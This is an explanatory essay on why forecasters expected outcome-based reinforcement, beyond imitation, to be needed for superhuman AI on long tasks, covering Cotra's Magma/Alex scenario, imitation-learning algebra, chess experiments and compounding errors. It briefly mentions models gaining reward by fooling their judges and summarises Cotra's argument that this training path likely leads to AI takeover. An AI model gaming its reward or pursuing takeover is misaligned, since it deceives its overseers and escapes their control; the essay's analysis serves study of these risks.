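# Why superhuman performance on long tasks was expected to need outcome-based reinforcement as well as imitation

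## The argument and the kinds of training it compares

Developers train large AI models in stages. In the first stage, a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values) learns to predict text, mostly written by people. In later stages, developers train the model to use this general ability for useful work by showing it examples of the work they want, or by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that go well.

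Around 2022, several people forecasting transformative AI (AI that speeds up science and technology enough to make the world very different) expected the reward stage to be necessary. They reasoned that copying people would bring a model to roughly the level of the people it copied. The most valuable tasks are long, and a developer would want a model that does them better than people do. The question also matters for safety, because training on reward, unlike plain copying, lets a model gain by fooling whoever gives the reward.

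### Prediction, imitation and reward

Every stage of training uses gradient descent. The model produces an output, a formula scores it, and a program changes the model's adjustable values so that it would score slightly better on that example. The program repeats this a huge number of times. The stages differ in how they score the output.

In *pretraining*, the model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. To lower its average penalty over a huge and varied collection of text, the model has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people reason. A model at the end of this stage, before any reinforcement, is called a *base model*.

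*Imitation learning* uses the same kind of penalty on narrower data. Each example pairs a situation with the action a person took in it, and the model learns to give that action a high probability. The model's *policy* is the resulting rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The simplest version of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. For a language model, pretraining closely resembles imitation, since writing each next word was also an action a person took.

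In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model acts without a recorded right action to match and receives a number as its reward. Gradient descent then makes the rewarded actions more likely. Training usually aims for a high discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, over an *episode*, which is one complete attempt at a task. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Imitation and a reward for winning can favor different moves in the same chess position. Suppose strong players choose move A 70% of the time and move B 30%, and nobody has ever played move C, which wins by force. Under imitation, a policy scores best by playing A and B in those proportions, and shifting any probability to C lowers its score. Under a reward for winning, C is the best choice, but the model has to try C at some point before training can reinforce it.

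That condition is one reason developers start with imitation. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei describes imitation as useful for getting a model's pass rate above zero. Once the model can make reasonable attempts, Wei advises letting it learn from its own attempts, since its strengths differ from a person's.

### A recipe in three stages

In July 2022, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, combined these pieces into a concrete plan. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do the remote work of a scientist or engineer. Alex receives an image of a computer screen and produces a keystroke or a mouse movement. Using only these inputs and outputs, it should eventually do whatever a researcher can do at a desk,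 such as write code, send emails, run design software and train other models.

Alex first learns to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, including text and video. Then it learns to imitate what a person would do after a given series of observations. Magma might collect the examples by recording its own employees' screens and keystrokes. In Cotra's recipe, this second stage only needs to get Alex to do at least roughly the sorts of things a person does at a computer, rather than hit random keys as an untrained network would. Excellent performance has to come from something other than imitation.

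In reinforcement learning, Magma runs Alex through many episodes, each a series of timesteps. In each timestep, Alex receives an observation, takes an action (which can be to do nothing), receives a new observation and sometimes gets a reward. The reward can come from a human judge, a game engine or another model. Training pushes Alex to maximise the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode.

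In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra describes an episode in which Alex investigates an odd phenomenon, forms hypotheses, runs experiments, settles on an explanation and writes the paper. That could take many millions of timesteps. Training on episodes this long is demanding, partly because the discount factor γ must be very close to 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than 0.01% of its value. For a reward a million steps away to keep about 37%, γ has to be 0.999999.

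Memory is another obstacle, because the networks of 2022 could not carry information over such long spans. Cotra's sketch therefore gives Alex a memory store that it can read from and write to, and that starts each episode empty. At every step, Alex also predicts the final reward, which should help training connect early decisions with their effect on the result.

Cotra keeps the prediction stage alongside reinforcement because it gives Alex its broad understanding. She contrasts two kinds of existing systems. Game-playing programs such as AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, arguably memorised large numbers of specific move sequences over far more games than any human plays. Language models such as GPT-3 respond fairly sensibly to requests they have never seen, which she attributes to the variety of their training text and how accurately they must predict it. Reinforcement on hard and varied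 tasks then builds on Alex's broad understanding, and she expects Magma to choose many of the tasks specifically to promote long-range planning.

She calls the plan a baseline because, by 2022, developers had already used each of its techniques on leading models of some kind. AlphaStar, for example, was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Alex would differ from these earlier models in scale and in the difficulty and range of its tasks.

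### Who judges, and what they judge

Cotra named the approach "human feedback on diverse tasks", or HFDT. The name is easy to misread because "human feedback" sounds like the opposite of a reward for results. Discussions of this subject often conflate several choices that a developer can make separately.

Training methods differ in three ways. The first is whether the model learns by imitation or from rewards. The second is the choice of *verifier*, which is whatever decides whether a proposed answer is right or good. It can be a person, a program such as a compiler, or a second model. The third is what the verifier judges. An *outcome-based reward* depends on the result of the work, such as a correct answer, a passed test or a profit. *Process supervision* trains on judgements of the individual steps, made without waiting for the result. The research organisation Ought was arguing for process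 supervision at about the same time.

Either a person or a program can judge the outcome or supervise the process. A person who marks only the final answer to a maths problem gives an outcome-based reward, and so does a program that tests finished code. A person who marks each line of a proof supervises the process, as does a program that checks each line of a formal proof.

Cotra's judges do both. They reward Alex after looking at its actions and at the outcomes of those actions, and the mixture varies from task to task:

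| Task in Cotra's recipe | Reward for the result | Reward for conduct, or for the judges' impression |
|---|---|---|
| Hard maths puzzles | How close the answer is to correct, in the judges' view, and how quickly it arrives | |
| Games such as chess, Go and poker | Score, or probability of winning | Whether the play looks sensible to experts; winning by cheating may earn much less than losing honestly |
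| Writing software | How efficiently the code runs; whether a compiler or a reviewer finds bugs | Style and good practice |
| Answering questions | | Whether evaluators believe the answer is truthful and helpful |
| Business advice | How things go when people act on the advice | How promising the ideas sound; a penalty for illegal or immoral plans |

For some tasks the judges may simply adopt an automatic score. Cotra compares this to an employee whose prospects depend on the opinion of a boss who relies heavily on sales figures. HFDT can therefore include outcome-based reinforcement, but it is not limited to it.

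The mixture also shifts towards outcomes once Magma puts Alex to work in the real world and continues training it. Cotra's examples of reward at this stage are mostly results: how efficient Alex's chip designs are, whether experiments support its hypotheses, and how much money it makes for Magma per day. Her reason is that people can no longer judge the details of Alex's work, such as whether a particular factory order was wise, but can still see whether profits are going up.

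The timing of rewards also matters. A reader of *Without specific countermeasures* guessed that developers would find it easier to train Alex on near-term results, which would leave it fairly short-sighted. Cotra replied in the comments that even if a typical episode lasted only an hour, the default would be to compute its reward as long after the fact as possible, because this would make Alex better at long-range planning. Magma could assign a best-guess reward immediately, so that training did not stall, and correct it as information came in. Under this plan, judging actions gradually becomes judging outcomes, even if the grading criteria don't mention outcomes, because a judge who returns to an episode three months later knows how things turned out.

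Her list of ideas that go beyond the baseline includes the reverse policy, in which evaluators base rewards mainly or entirely on honest procedure rather than good results. So she thought process supervision was possible, but did not expect it from a company that took the most straightforward path.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind the 2022 forecasts can be laid out like this:

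1. A model that learns only by copying people stops near the level of the people it copies.
2. Long tasks are especially hard to learn by copying.
3. Rewarding outcomes can take a model further than copying does.
4. Competition makes developers use the training that takes their models furthest.

*Conclusion:* AI systems that outperform people on long tasks will come from outcome-based reinforcement, on top of pretraining and imitation.

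Premises 1 to 3 are claims about machine learning, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them. Premise 4 is a claim about companies. The argument needs premise 2 because its conclusion is about long tasks. Someone could reject premise 2 and still think that reward is necessary for superhuman play in a short game.

People still argue for versions of premise 1. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement-learning researchers, as writing that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge to be had from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". This claim is slightly different from premise 1, because models could learn all they can from human data and still be well below the best people, or could pass the best people by combining what many of them know. Silver and Sutton were also arguing for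 their own alternative, agents that learn from experience, so the remark is better read as a statement of the position than as independent evidence for it.

The premises don't fully establish the conclusion. If copying stops near human level and rewarding outcomes goes further, then outcome rewards are *one* way past the limit. To show that developers *need* them, the argument also has to rule out the alternatives, mainly better imitation, search (producing many candidate answers and keeping the best) and ratings of each step. Premise 4 helps in part, because a developer in a race may not wait for a slower or more expensive method even if one exists. But it supports a prediction that developers will use outcome rewards, which could be true even if they don't need them.

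### What Cotra assumed and what she argued

It would be easy to cite the essay as a defence of these premises, and it isn't one. Cotra argues for a conditional conclusion: *if* three assumptions hold, an AI takeover is more likely than not. Two of the three bear on the argument here. (The third is that the company takes only basic and obvious safety measures.)

The "HFDT scales far" assumption is that training larger models on harder tasks, without changing the basic strategy, will eventually produce models that can advance frontier science on their own. Cotra says she finds this plausible enough to examine, but she does not defend it in the essay. She allows that the method may not work at all, because the necessary model might be unaffordable, Magma might fail to build tasks that are hard and varied enough, or the optimisation might run into trouble. There was reason for doubt in 2022,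 because reinforcement learning from human feedback had mostly worked on short tasks with frequent and accurate feedback, which a research project does not offer.

Under the "racing forward" assumption, Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can. Cotra says she is *not* picturing a company that trains a "quite powerful" model and stops there, and one of her examples of such a model is one that imitates what a human would do in a variety of situations. The assumption therefore rules out an imitation-only model before the argument starts. It also presupposes that such a model would be weaker than what Magma could otherwise build, which is close to premise 1, and Cotra gives no separate argument for this. She expected real pressure to race, but she adopted the assumption as a starting point for discussion and said she was not asserting it as true.

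The Alex story was also not her central forecast. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and systems that learn much of what they know from years of deployment. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and thought something like the Alex recipe was most likely in that case. The essay precisely describes the training that forecasters had in mind, but the evidence for the premises has to come from elsewhere.

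### Four meanings of "superhuman"

Premise 1 also depends on what "superhuman" means. The word can mean at least four different things, and copying people rules out some of them much less clearly than others.

A model can be superhuman through speed alone. A perfect copy of a competent engineer that runs at fifty times the engineer's speed would be commercially important, although it would never have an idea the engineer would not have had. The forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes making fast copies by putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, recording what they type in response, and training a model to imitate them. The copies could run much faster than a human thinks, and there could be very many of them.

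Imitation can give a model a broader range of skills than any person it learned from. A model that competently copies lawyers, chemists and translators of Hungarian poetry can do all three jobs, even if it does none of them better than the people it copies.

People get tired and skip checks, so a system could be superhuman by being more reliable at work that people already know how to do. A model's best performance is a poor guide to its reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years to decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. For 90% reliability, the forecast is more like hours or days. Such a model would be far beyond any individual programmer by the 50% standard, but might fall short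 of a careful programmer by the 90% standard.

"Superhuman" can mean *able to do what no person can*. Cotra's example is the Go program AlphaGo, which has learned things about the game that no human knows. The winning move C in the chess example is another. Premise 1 is most plausible under this meaning, because people can't demonstrate something that none of them can do.

The forecasts did not always depend on that last meaning. Magma wants models that are "(at least collectively)" far more capable than humans, and Cotra pictures hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex, each able to write hundreds of lines of code or read thousands of pages in a few minutes. Much of that workforce's transformative effect comes from its speed and size. If enough fast copies of good human researchers could transform science by themselves, a limit near human level would matter much less than the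 argument supposes. The limit, if it exists, would still matter a great deal if the work depends on steps that no human researcher would think to take.

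## Whether copying people limits a model to human level

The argument that copying people leads to roughly human performance (premise 1) starts from the penalty that imitation uses, and its simplest form is a few lines of algebra.

### What a perfect copy does

Suppose that in some situation people take action *a* with probability p(a), and the model gives that action probability q(a). The model's average penalty is the *cross-entropy*:

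H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) ln q(a)

The sum runs over all possible actions. The same quantity splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the data. It measures how varied people's actions are and does not depend on the model. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)], which measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore gets its lowest penalty by taking each action exactly as often as people do, regardless of whether the action works.

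For example, suppose people do a job by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10% of the time. Method A succeeds in 60% of cases, and method B in 95%. Method C succeeds in 99% of cases, but almost nobody uses it. A model that copies people perfectly almost never uses C either, and it succeeds 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5% of the time.

A policy with the proportions reversed, using B 90% of the time, would succeed 91.5% of the time, but its average penalty would be about 2.08, against 0.33 for the perfect copy. Gradient descent on this penalty would turn the better policy into the worse one.

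*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) uses the same identity to explain why a chess network that copies a search program gives probability to several moves. The network learned from how often the search visited each move, so putting nearly all its probability on one move would incur a large penalty in every position where the search had spread its visits.

"Human level" is ambiguous in the example. Suppose the 90/10 split arises because nine people in ten always use A and one in ten always uses B. The copy then does slightly better than most people and much worse than the best ones. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this in *Transcendence*. They assume that the learner has unlimited data, all the experts face the same inputs, and an expert chosen at random responds to each input. The learned distribution is then the plain average of the experts'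 distributions. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the copy's score is the average of the experts' scores and can't exceed the best expert's score.

In this setting, premise 1 is too generous to copying, if anything. But real models and real data break several of the assumptions.

### What the words leave out

Some people also expected copying to go badly because a dataset of words omits most of what people do when they think. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in June 2022 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, which is on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He writes in item 32 that words are only an outer layer of thought and that the processes underneath can't go into any dataset. For instance, a grandmaster's remark that the knight belongs on f5 leaves out the dozens of positions the grandmaster considered and rejected. Yudkowsky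 concludes that it is "hard and probably impossible" to train a powerful system entirely on imitating what people say and write.

He allows one exception, for a system powerful enough to contain inner intelligences that figure out the humans, but he thinks such a system would no longer really be imitating human thought. So the item is partly about safety. If imitation is appealing because the model thinks like a person, a model that produces human-level text in some other way lacks that appeal.

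One reader replied that children also have to learn to think by imitating other people's words and visible behaviour. The reader granted that human genes may supply key ingredients that an artificial network lacks, but saw no way to be confident of that. A second reader thought it an open question whether powerful systems need reinforcement learning at all, since a model might become an agent by imitating one. This reader expected imitation of language to be competitive at highly cognitive work, such as general decision-making, but not at fine motor control. A third reader defended item 32, arguing that a system that models human text at human level must be doing something on a par with human thought to work out what people would say.

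Item 32 gives a good reason to expect copying to be inefficient, but it doesn't show that copying limits a model to human level. A model doesn't have to reproduce the process in someone's head, because any process that gives the same probabilities to the same words gets the same penalty. But how much of their reasoning the writers leave out seems to matter. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) cites an argument that some tasks with several reasoning steps can be learned by prediction only when the training text spells out each step.

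### Why prediction has no human ceiling

Yudkowsky (2023) also makes a point against a human ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) He imagines a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever writes the page can easily pick the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first, so it has to factor the product to predict what comes next. For large enough primes, nobody knows how to do this in a reasonable time.

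Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. To predict the results section of a paper, a model has to work out how the experiment came out, which the scientist only had to copy down. It has to anticipate the specific errors that writers make without trying. It also has to predict each word in a fixed number of computational steps, even in passages that people spent hours on.

This is compatible with the algebra above, because p is the distribution of the next piece of text *given everything before it*. When the earlier text nearly determines the later text, a model can match p only by working out the later text from the earlier text, however difficult that is.

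Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a reply that a GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people would say, or *via* predicting it. His test is to ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story, then to predict what a person would say while reasoning step by step about the same outcome. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways, but that copying human steps was the most useful for most economically relevant tasks. He also expected AI to be transformative well before training got near the theoretical limit.

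He did not think the difficulty of the full task was very informative either. He compared it to a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program that wins a third of its games has not done anything impressive. Similarly, we can infer little from the unpredictable primes on the internet about a model that is nowhere near predicting them.

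Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about how much it shows. One complained that it argues only that GPTs are trained on a prediction task, but then draws a larger conclusion about what GPTs *are*. Another defended a narrower reading, that the prediction objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human level. This narrower claim is correct, and it refutes a crude version of premise 1 that some people hold. One commenter had heard skilled Google engineers say that huge networks cannot exceed human intelligence because the internet is only as intelligent as the people who wrote it.

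### How people compare with small language models

Language models have been better than people at next-word prediction for some time. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). They built a website where players guessed each next *token* (a word or a piece of a word) in a random stretch of web text and saw the right answer after every guess. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every player.

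Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from the odd way these models split words into tokens. The gap was considerably narrower when only whole-word tokens were counted, although this filter also removes many rare names, which models are good at predicting.

A language model's training penalty depends on the probabilities it assigns rather than on a single best guess. So Shlegeris and colleagues ran a second game in which 54 people saw two candidate tokens, one of them real, and said how confident they were in each. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated the probabilities people would assign to the real token, and people again did worse than a small version of GPT-2. This result is weaker because the estimate assumes that everyone has the same probabilities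 in mind, players could choose from only 11 levels of confidence, and some found the scoring hard to understand. People may have done worse partly because they are bad at stating probabilities.

An earlier write-up of the project, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, notes that its estimate of human performance conflicts with a classic one by Claude Shannon, whose subjects did better. Shannon tested only two people, his wife and the engineer Bernard Oliver, who may have been more skilled or better practised. He also used a different text.

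### Why a better predictor need not act better

These small models were better than people at predicting text, but Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people still write more coherently than GPT-2. They explain that writing coherently only requires finding one reasonable way to continue, while predicting well requires a model to weigh every plausible continuation, so it uses much of its limited capacity on features that don't affect coherence. The earlier write-up makes the related point that a lot of prediction consists of guessing sentence structure and word choice, which most applications don't need.

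*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* raises the possibility that the models' advantage also comes from how much they have memorised, and notes that a good next-token predictor could still be bad at planning. The guessing game gives little evidence about planning, because players and models always continued from the true text rather than from their own earlier guesses.

A more basic problem is that even a model with unlimited capacity would reproduce the mistakes of the people it imitates. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game and no computer games. To predict the next move of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, it would need a brilliant understanding of chess and a detailed model of Carlsen's habits and lapses. But when this GPT plays a game, it makes the move it expects Carlsen to make. The chess program Stockfish, which tries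 to win, would easily beat it. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays you and correctly guesses your errors. He is right that she needn't be as error-prone as you are, but her performance still contains your errors.

A network can contain knowledge that it doesn't use when it acts. Miłosz and colleagues describe a possible case in chess networks trained to copy a search program. Earlier researchers found that, on puzzles with only one winning move, the network often computes that move in its middle layers, but its final layer then overrides it in favour of a safer one. Those researchers studied a smaller network, and it copied a program rather than a person, so this illustrates the mechanism more than it provides evidence about models that copy people.

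### Averaging out individual mistakes

Developers can make a model favor its most probable action more than it learned to by lowering its *temperature*, τ, below 1. This raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, a 90/10 split becomes roughly 99/1. As τ approaches zero, the model always takes its most probable action.

In the A/B/C example, a temperature near zero makes the model slightly worse, because it always uses A and its success rate falls from 63.5% to 60%. A low temperature helps when people mostly make different mistakes. Suppose every player of a game finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A perfect copy also finds the best move 40% of the time, but at a temperature near zero it finds the best move every time. Zhang and colleagues describe low temperature as a majority vote among the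 experts, and prove that it can beat even a single expert whose mistakes are random.

They tested this by training several networks on human chess games from the website Lichess. Each network learned to predict game transcripts one character at a time, and saw only games by players below a rating cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks never saw a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three strengths, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

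At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, though *Transcendence* elsewhere gives about 1450 for the first. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 450-point lead should score about 93%, so the first network played well above the best players it learned from. It surpassed them only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

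The gain came from fairly few positions. For the network capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. As support, they found that the stronger group's moves varied less in common positions. If they are right, averaging stops helping once most players share the remaining errors, and in this experiment that happened far below the level of a strong club player.

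The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because chess ratings depend on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues mention a chess network rated 2895 against people online and 2299 in a tournament of programs. The networks in *Transcendence* were rated on games against Stockfish, whose own ratings came from games against bots, while the networks' teachers were rated on games against people. The comparison between temperatures doesn't have this problem, since the opponents were the same at each temperature.

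Zhang and colleagues also say plainly that their results are no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert.

### Combining what different people know

The proof that a copy can't beat the best expert also assumes that every expert is equally likely to respond to every input. In practice, lawyers write most of the text about law and cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% in the other's, and each writes only about their own. On a test split equally between the two fields, either expert would score 50%. A model that copied their writing perfectly would score 90%, without any change in temperature.

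Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this and other ways a model can outperform its individual teachers. They invented a world of people, places and facts, and generated text from simulated experts so they could control what each expert knew. In the first experiment, the experts' false beliefs were independent of each other. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on their text answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature.

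In the second, the experts had different specialities, and each knew 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy also improved as the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues show that a model that imitates them can beat both only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to be the one who answers it. In the running example, the model could therefore still learn to use method B if the few people who use B also write most of the manuals. Imitation could also give worse results if the people who write the most are the ones who know the least.

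The third experiment comes closest to testing whether a model can produce new knowledge. One expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that founder was born, so neither could say where the company's founder was born. The training data included each fact separately, plus 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know. The model correctly answered 34% of the questions that no single expert could answer, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts occur together. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it answered over 60% correctly. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's item 32, since the model did much better when its text included the step that a person might leave unspoken.

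Answers like these go beyond any one person, but they follow from facts that people had already written down. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", meaning the learning of an ability that wasn't in the data. All three experiments also used artificial facts, which have clear right answers and none of the incentives that lead people to write about things they don't understand.

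### Asking for a good result

A language model's output depends on its context, so another option is to prompt it for the behaviour that goes with success. If the training data give the result of each attempt before the actions, the model learns what people did in the attempts that succeeded. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, does this by giving the model, before each action, the total reward still to come. At test time, the user enters a high value for that reward.

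Bayes' rule tells us what a perfect copy does in response:

P(action | success) = P(action) × P(success | action) / P(success)

For method B, this is 0.10 × 0.95 / 0.635, or about 15%. Asking for success therefore raises B's share from 10% to about 15% and the model's success rate from 63.5% to 65.2%. The improvement is small because A produces most of the successes. In 1,000 attempts by people, A succeeds 540 times and B only 95 times, so a model asked to act like someone who succeeded will usually use A.

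The equation also limits what the request can achieve. It multiplies an action's probability by the ratio of its success rate to the average success rate. No success rate can exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the average. Here, no method can become more than about 1.6 times as common as it was. If people use C once in 10,000 attempts, a model asked for success will use it less than twice in 10,000.

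The method works much better when results don't depend on luck. If A always failed and B always succeeded, asking for success would make the model use B every time. When luck plays a large role, the model partly learns to imitate people who were lucky. For example, if the only people in the data who became rich overnight won the lottery, a model asked to get rich overnight will buy a lottery ticket.

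Asking for a better track record can remove much of the luck. Suppose again that one person in ten always uses B and nearly everyone else always uses A. If the user asks for the behaviour of someone who has succeeded ten times in a row, B's share rises to about 92%, and so does the success rate. The model then performs close to the level of the best people in the data instead of the average. C is still very hard to reach this way. If one person in 10,000 always used C, the user would have to ask for around 170 successes in a row before C became as likely as B, and hardly anyone in the data would have such a record. No request would produce C if nobody in the data used it.

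Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay thought that this approach could give superhuman chess. If the training data name the winner before the moves, then a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when told that White wins. This seems too optimistic for human games. Conditioning on a win should remove many blunders, since a move that usually loses is rare in won games. But people also win because their opponents blunder, and a real opponent may not oblige. A move that no human player would consider is also absent from the games that humans won. (The networks in *Transcendence* couldn't have used the trick anyway, because the result came at the end of each transcript.)

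### What kind of ceiling is left

Premise 1 is no argument against superhuman speed, which doesn't depend on the training objective. It is also only a weak argument against superhuman breadth, since copying is especially good at producing breadth because people tend to write about what they know.

Sampling at low temperature can remove slips that different people make in different places, so a model could be more reliable than anyone it learned from. Mistakes that most people make remain, and low temperature can entrench them, as the A/B/C example shows.

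The premise is strongest for work that no person can do, though even there it hasn't been proven for every possible predictor. A model that became good enough at predicting text could, in principle, learn to compute things that no human can, and it can also combine facts that no one person knew. But neither ability makes the model more likely to use method C than method A. For that, its training has to compare methods by how well they work. A developer could train the model to copy only successful attempts, perhaps repeating the process many times, or could reward success directly. Both approaches require someone or something to try C first.

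## Why long tasks are harder to learn from demonstrations

People who thought long tasks were especially hard to learn by imitation (premise 2) had two reasons. An imitating model's small mistakes can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, and good records of long tasks are scarce.

### How small mistakes compound

Suppose someone records an expert driving a kart around a track and trains a network to copy the steering. The expert stays near the middle, so almost every recorded image shows the track from there, and the network steers very well in that position. Now and then it turns slightly too late and drifts towards the edge, where the view is unlike anything in its training data. Its steering gets worse, so it drifts further and eventually falls off the track. The expert could easily have corrected the drift but never drifted, so the recordings contain no corrections to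 copy.

Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) calculates how bad this can get. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy has a chance ε of departing from the expert's action *in the situations the expert reaches*. The copy's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the copy can make its first mistake, and the other from the number of later steps that mistake can spoil.

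For example, a single mistake in a task might put the copy off course for good, so that every step from then on counts as a failure. If the copy makes one mistake in 10,000 steps, it will spoil an average of 0.5 steps in a 100-step task and 48 in a 1,000-step task. The longer task has ten times as many steps but almost a hundred times as many spoiled ones. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the averages would be 0.01 and 0.1.

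Errors can also compound in text, because a language model is trained to predict each word from the true words before it, but in use it continues from its own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which an error makes later outputs wrong until another error cancels it. By their formula, a 1% error rate in training becomes nearly 29 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100. These are worst cases. Errors do compound this badly in some tasks, but the theorem doesn't show how many.

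### Asking the expert about the copy's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation":

1. Train a copy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the copy attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

The extra cost now grows roughly as uTε, where ε measures mistakes in the situations that the *copy* reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task even for an expert, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain copying's.

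In the racing game Super Tux Kart, more laps from a human expert did not improve plain copying, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. Ross and colleagues also tried Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a plain copy that ended up right against one often stayed stuck there. With DAgger, Mario got about 3,000 units through stages around 4,200 units long. The controllers in both games were very simple by today's standards, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to large networks. But a larger network still can't learn to recover from a mistake if its data contain no examples of that recovery, unless it can generalize from something else it has learned.

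DAgger takes much more expert effort on long professional work. Someone watching a driving game can tell at a glance which way to steer, but if a model has mismanaged a research project for three weeks, the expert first has to work out what state the project is in. DAgger is also still imitation, so at best the model learns to recover as the expert would. Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains a model in the situations it gets itself into, but it can work with only a judgement of how the attempt turned out.

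### A calculation that often misleads

People often explain the difficulty of long tasks with simple arithmetic. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of completing a 100-step task and about a 0.7% chance of completing a 500-step task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to ask how long a task the model can complete with success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

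H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With 99% accuracy per step, a model can complete a 69-step task half the time, and raising accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps. An improvement that would look trivial on a test of single steps therefore makes tasks ten times as long feasible. Sinha and colleagues note that Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The same assumptions can support pessimism or optimism, depending on how quickly accuracy per step is expected to improve.

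The calculation assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of error and that the model never corrects itself. This is not really compounding error, because a mistake doesn't make later ones more likely. The assumption that the model never corrects itself is badly wrong for a lot of valuable work. Programmers make mistakes all day and still finish large projects, because compilers, tests and colleagues catch many of them.

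If a model notices and repairs 90% of its errors before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. Its success rate then rises from 37% to 90% on 100-step tasks, and from 0.7% to 61% on 500-step tasks. If it repairs 99% of its errors, it completes 95% of the 500-step tasks. This only works for errors the model can notice and undo, which excludes a wrong assumption nobody checks or an email already sent.

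### When copying copes with length

The T² result assumes a given error rate per step. But a longer demonstration also gives the learner more data, and under some conditions this fully offsets the effect of the extra length.

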